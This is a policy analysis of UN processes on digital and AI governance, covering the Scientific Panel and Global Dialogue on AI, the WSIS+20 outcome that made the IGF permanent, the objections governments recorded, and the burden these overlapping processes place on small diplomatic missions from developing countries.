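Experience so far favours the sceptics, though the panel published its first findings only in July 2026. The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025, denounced global governance a month later, voted against the experts in February and was absent from Geneva. CSIS concluded early on that American rejection substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance. US companies have been more willing to take part, and Microsoft and Meta spoke at the launch in September 2025. However, speaking required little of them and helped their reputations, as CSIS observed.

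In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Gupta (2026) made the more basic criticism that a lack of evidence was not what prevented action, arguing that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms under discussion years before. They found that the panel and the dialogue seldom identified who was responsible for those harms. They want mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for AI companies, which would require powers that the General Assembly gave neither body. Participants at a side event in Geneva similarly concluded that UN-style processes had created places to talk, but that it remained unclear how outsiders' contributions affect the results, according to the Global Network Initiative, which helped organise the event.

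De Mooij singled out child protection as a prominent theme in Geneva, where the co-chairs concluded that everyone must consider it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes another meeting that summer, at which advanced economies made commitments on age-appropriate AI and on coordinated measures against AI-generated abuse material. A small group of similar countries evidently found it easier to be specific, but most of the world had no say in what they agreed.

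The bodies are more likely to influence governments that have few experts. A ministry that cannot test a model can at least read an independent assessment of it before buying a system or writing a law. According to Mila (2026), the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, Bengio and Ressa described their report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. This influence would appear in procurement rules and national laws, probably years later. Neither Chatham House nor Aneja and Gupta, writing in the weeks after the Geneva meeting, named a law or a company policy that had changed because of the panel or the dialogue.

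## Overlapping UN processes and the countries that cannot follow them all

Governments with few experts may gain the most from an independent report on AI, but they also have to send someone to the meetings where states discuss it. By 2024 diplomats were complaining that the UN held too many such meetings and that the compact would add more. Teleanu responded to these complaints at the Geneva session on 30 May 2024.

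### Where the duplication lies

Teleanu said people kept talking about duplication without stepping back to look for it. She went through what the draft compact would add and concluded, "There's not much new". According to Digital Watch's transcript, her list consisted of the AI proposals, work on data governance under the General Assembly, and a high-level meeting after two years to review the compact.

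Teleanu saw two overlaps. States would soon be reviewing the compact, WSIS and the 2030 Agenda, which contains the UN's development goals, and she suggested coordinating the three reviews to avoid overloading understaffed missions. The CSTD, the UN's science and technology commission in Geneva, already had a role in data governance, and she wanted its work linked more closely to the new process. Governments later went further and gave the task to the CSTD itself, which now has a working group on data governance. This overlap was easier to fix than duplication in general because the two bodies involved were known.

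However, the number of new processes is a poor measure of the burden on a mission, because an official may miss half the meetings even when few of them are new.

When an audience member asked what she hoped for from WSIS+20, Teleanu advised against renegotiating the WSIS agreements of 2003 and 2005, which would be "painful for everyone". She said governments should check which promises they had kept, then ask what countries and local communities needed to carry out the rest. This led to her joke about merging all the documents with AI. Software could produce a single list of goals, but governments would still have to agree on it, and many of the differences between the documents exist because governments could not agree.

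Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Process*, an unsigned page, describes a simpler experiment with the old agreements. Staff replaced "information and communication technology" with "digital technology" and "information society" with "digital society", and concluded that the documents were still relevant. This supports leaving the texts unchanged, though general goals tend to stay relevant whether or not anyone meets them.

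### A single body, many bodies or the existing ones

An Indian delegate at the session wanted one UN body for all technology. The delegate pointed out that UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the Advisory Body were all working on AI already, and asked where the new panel and fund would be housed. The delegate said India was "very confused" about where to represent itself and found it hard to speak up at every event. India is a large country, so the problem is not limited to states with small missions.

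Renata Dwan, the UN adviser, replied that digital policy could not all sit "in one house", because health, agriculture and the environment each have a digital side. She preferred to have the UN technology envoy's office coordinate the work, and doubted that anyone could reduce the number of events.

Dwan was probably right about a single body, which would need specialists in every field that uses computers. But the delegate also wanted to know where to go, and the UN could help with that without merging any bodies. The *Non paper on WSIS plus* (2025), an informal discussion paper written for the review, proposed a help desk to direct requests from developing countries to the right UN office. Governments did not include a help desk in the WSIS+20 outcome.

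A Swiss government representative wrote in the online chat that the UN's financial crisis was a reason to keep things simple and build on existing processes such as WSIS. Switzerland has an interest in this, since much of the WSIS work takes place in Geneva. Soraya Zanardo, a diplomat at the Belgian mission representing Wallonia-Brussels, said a practical reason to involve Geneva was that missions there had built up digital expertise that their counterparts in New York often lacked. Her New York colleagues were asking her side many questions to negotiate the compact. Dwan agreed that Geneva was more open to civil society, but thought New York was better at forcing separate subjects together.

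### What governments decided at WSIS+20

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (resolution 80/173, 2025) concluded the WSIS+20 review on 17 December 2025. As Teleanu had advised, governments reaffirmed the 2003 and 2005 agreements instead of reopening them. They still had to negotiate 127 new paragraphs, and the talks nearly failed.

CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary published after the adoption, describes the last week of negotiations. By 11 December most of the paragraphs were in brackets, marking them as disputed. The co-facilitators tried a silence procedure, but governments challenged 55 paragraphs and the United States said it could not support the document. A further draft also failed. The President of the General Assembly then put together a compromise overnight, and delegations saw it on the morning the final meeting opened.

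The most definite result is that governments made the IGF a permanent UN forum. They had previously given it only temporary mandates, most recently a ten-year one in 2015. The UN Secretariat estimated that making the forum permanent and strengthening its staff would require six posts and about $1.4 million, with costs from 2027 onwards to be included in later budgets. It warned that it could act only if the UN had enough cash. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to propose lasting funding for the forum.

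Making the IGF permanent was less controversial than the role of governments in it. Some states wanted a separate governmental segment, partly because the 2005 Tunis Agenda had promised "enhanced cooperation" among governments on internet policy and two working groups had failed to agree on what that required. Others feared that this would weaken the position of companies, engineers and civil society. The compromise is a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) observed that it would only become clear in practice whether this adds anything to the IGF's existing track for parliamentarians.

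Governments followed part of Teleanu's advice on linking WSIS and the compact. They asked the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which UN agencies coordinate their digital work, to write a joint road map for carrying out both agreements. But the compact's review in 2027, the 2030 Agenda's in 2030 and the next WSIS review in 2035 remain separate, though each is supposed to take account of the others. The *Non paper on WSIS plus* had suggested the simpler option of a combined review of WSIS and the compact every five years from 2030, with the 2027 meeting as a midterm check.

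UNGIS's *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) appeared on 15 April and relies on existing mechanisms, including the IGF and the annual WSIS Forum. At the CSTD's consultation six days later, Switzerland said it was time to put the December agreement into action.

Coordination has also created more to read. In 2027 the CSTD is due to receive implementation plans for each area of WSIS work, recommendations on financing, and a review of the statistics used to measure progress. In *Twenty Years On*, Payne and McDonald (2026) counted the new plans and targets as real progress and were surprised that WSIS had lacked such a road map. The plans will help an official who is short of time only if they replace some of the older reports.

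The resolution's short section on AI does not create an alternative to the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. Governments noted the compact's approach and concentrated on training. They asked a group of UN agencies to map existing AI courses and programmes, find the gaps and fill them, for example with a fellowship for government officials. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, some states worried that this would duplicate existing work. The mapping was a sensible way to check for duplication, but governments suggested the fellowship before the mapping had been done.

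Teleanu is not known to have signed an analysis of the resolution. The *Non paper on WSIS plus* referred readers who wanted more detail on the review to slides she had prepared in April 2025, eight months before the outcome. Their title, *WSIS+20 and AI negotiations*, suggests they also covered the talks on the panel and dialogue.

### The objections

No government asked for a vote, but many recorded objections. The table summarises the main ones from the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

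| Government or group | Main objections |
|---|---|
| United States | References to the compact and the Scientific Panel; the AI fellowship; language on gender, climate and disinformation |
| G77 and China | No mention of "common but differentiated responsibilities"; weak language on finance; lack of transparency in the final talks |
| India | The same omission; too little on finance and technology transfer; a poorly organised process |
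| Iran | The human rights section; use of the IGF as a substitute for cooperation among governments |
| Russia | Paragraphs on information integrity; a digital role for the UN human rights office |
| Argentina | References to the compact and the 2030 Agenda; language on gender and disinformation |
| Saudi Arabia | Language on sexual violence and reproductive health; the undefined term "community networks" |
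| Nigeria | Reserved the right to interpret terms on sexual violence and reproductive health under its own laws |
| Israel | A reference to countries and territories under foreign occupation |
| Ukraine | Criticism of unilateral economic measures |

"Common but differentiated responsibilities" is the principle that all countries share a duty but those with greater means should do more. India called its omission a "dangerous precedent".

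The American and Argentine objections matter most for coordination because both governments distanced themselves from the compact. Linking WSIS to the compact saves effort for states that accept both, but it ties a twenty-year-old process to a document that the United States opposes. Payne and McDonald reported that the United States later withdrew from the UN department that administers the IGF, which would likely affect funding.

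### What developing countries found missing

In May 2024, Teleanu was asked what the compact lacked. She first said it needed a clearer plan for carrying it out, including what governments themselves thought each UN process should contribute. She then passed on points she had heard from developing countries that week. The draft mentioned local needs and realities, but she wanted more focus on them. She cited the ambassador of Mauritius, who had said that people were discussing AI while some places still had no electricity.

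The paragraph on training public servants covered only the skills to develop inclusive public services, and she thought officials needed training in many more areas. Communities in Africa and the Arab world had asked for more on multilingualism and cultural diversity, which the draft connected mainly to digital skills.

The WSIS+20 outcome addresses some of these concerns. Governments called for local content in many languages and for services that speakers of minority languages can use. They also supported training civil servants and judges in the wider problems of digital governance, which is close to what Teleanu had asked for. The outcome does less about electricity. It mentions energy access in a paragraph about the power and water that digital technology consumes, but makes no commitment to supply anyone. According to ITU figures in the resolution, 94% of people in high-income countries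 use the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries.

### The study of African digital diplomacy

Two years before the Geneva session, DiploFoundation had examined the problem of representation in *Stronger Digital Voices from Africa* (2022), a 201-page study of how African countries pursue their interests in international digital policy. It draws on more than 500 references and includes case studies of eight countries. The researchers looked beyond foreign ministries to software developers, businesses and local communities because they reasoned that countries with few specialist diplomats need to use whatever expertise they have.

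The study found that most African countries were at an early stage of digital diplomacy, but that many had practices others could copy. The catalogue description credits it to DiploFoundation without naming individual authors, so it does not show how much of the work was Teleanu's. Kurbalija took part when DiploFoundation presented the study at the IGF in Addis Ababa later that year.

Digital Watch's *Strengthening African voices in global digital policy*, which reports on that discussion, distinguishes three places where Africa needs representation: meetings between governments, open forums such as the IGF, and companies and international civil society groups. Participants saw the last as especially difficult, because Africans do not have an equal presence in large companies and international organisations. Sending more diplomats would not solve that, because a ministry cannot place its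 citizens in the company that decides which languages a product will support.

### A small mission's calendar

Henri Monceau, the ambassador who moderated the May 2024 session, recalled talking to delegations in New York about a year earlier, when preparations for the compact were beginning. Many told him that they had no digital experts and very few staff to cover all the subjects of the Summit of the Future, where states would adopt the compact. He added that only six of the roughly one hundred countries taking part in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce were African.

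In 2027, one official would face five processes, not counting cybersecurity, trade or the ITU's own meetings. The CSTD meets to consider the new WSIS reports. The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York in May, after months of consultations. The WSIS Forum and the IGF each hold their annual meetings, and the General Assembly reviews the compact in the session that begins in September. The same official may also be responsible for health or human rights.

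A country that skips the WSIS Forum mostly loses contacts and information, but if it skips the consultations before the Dialogue or the compact's review, other governments may settle wording that it will then have to accept or oppose alone. It therefore makes sense for a small mission to put negotiations first and follow the open forums through reports, such as DiploFoundation's summaries.

### Information and influence

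Summaries can save such an official many hours, but someone who has no time to attend a meeting probably has no time to check the recording either, and is therefore the reader most likely to be misled by errors such as the invented "Open Source Summit". That risk may be acceptable when deciding which meeting to follow up, but not when preparing a national position.

Better summaries would not have helped much in the last days of WSIS+20. Governments negotiated behind closed doers, civil society could not even observe, and the co-facilitators held separate talks with the states that had objected under the silence procedure. Afterwards the G77 complained that members had not shared information equally. Its diplomats were entitled to be in the room, but they lacked access to the bargaining among a few governments, which training courses and transcripts do not provide.

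The G77's results also show the limits of numbers and knowledge without money. The group makes up about two-thirds of the General Assembly, and it knew it wanted new ways to finance digital development and stronger commitments on AI training and technology transfer. The United States opposed new financial mechanisms, while the European Union preferred to improve existing ones. The group got an internal UN task force, led by the ITU, to study the gaps. Payne and McDonald partly blamed this outcome on disagreements within the bloc, which made it harder to press any single demand. A small state may therefore gain more from agreeing on two or three priorities with its neighbours than from following every process on its own.

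Still, information can lead to influence when it reaches negotiators. The questions that Zanardo's colleagues sent from New York to Geneva are a modest example, since the answers went to people working on the compact's text. Training takes longer to work but can do more, because it produces officials who know the older agreements and the other delegates. Teleanu's career is an example, though she had the Romanian parliament's support.

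Iran complained at the adoption that the outcome merely acknowledged the barriers to developing countries' participation and set up no predictable support. This criticism is largely fair, because governments recognised in the resolution that many countries cannot participate fully for lack of money, technical means and institutions, but promised no fund for travel or for staff at small missions. The AI fellowship comes closest to such support, and India thought it could be a "game-changer" for developing countries, but governments specified neither its budget nor the number of places.
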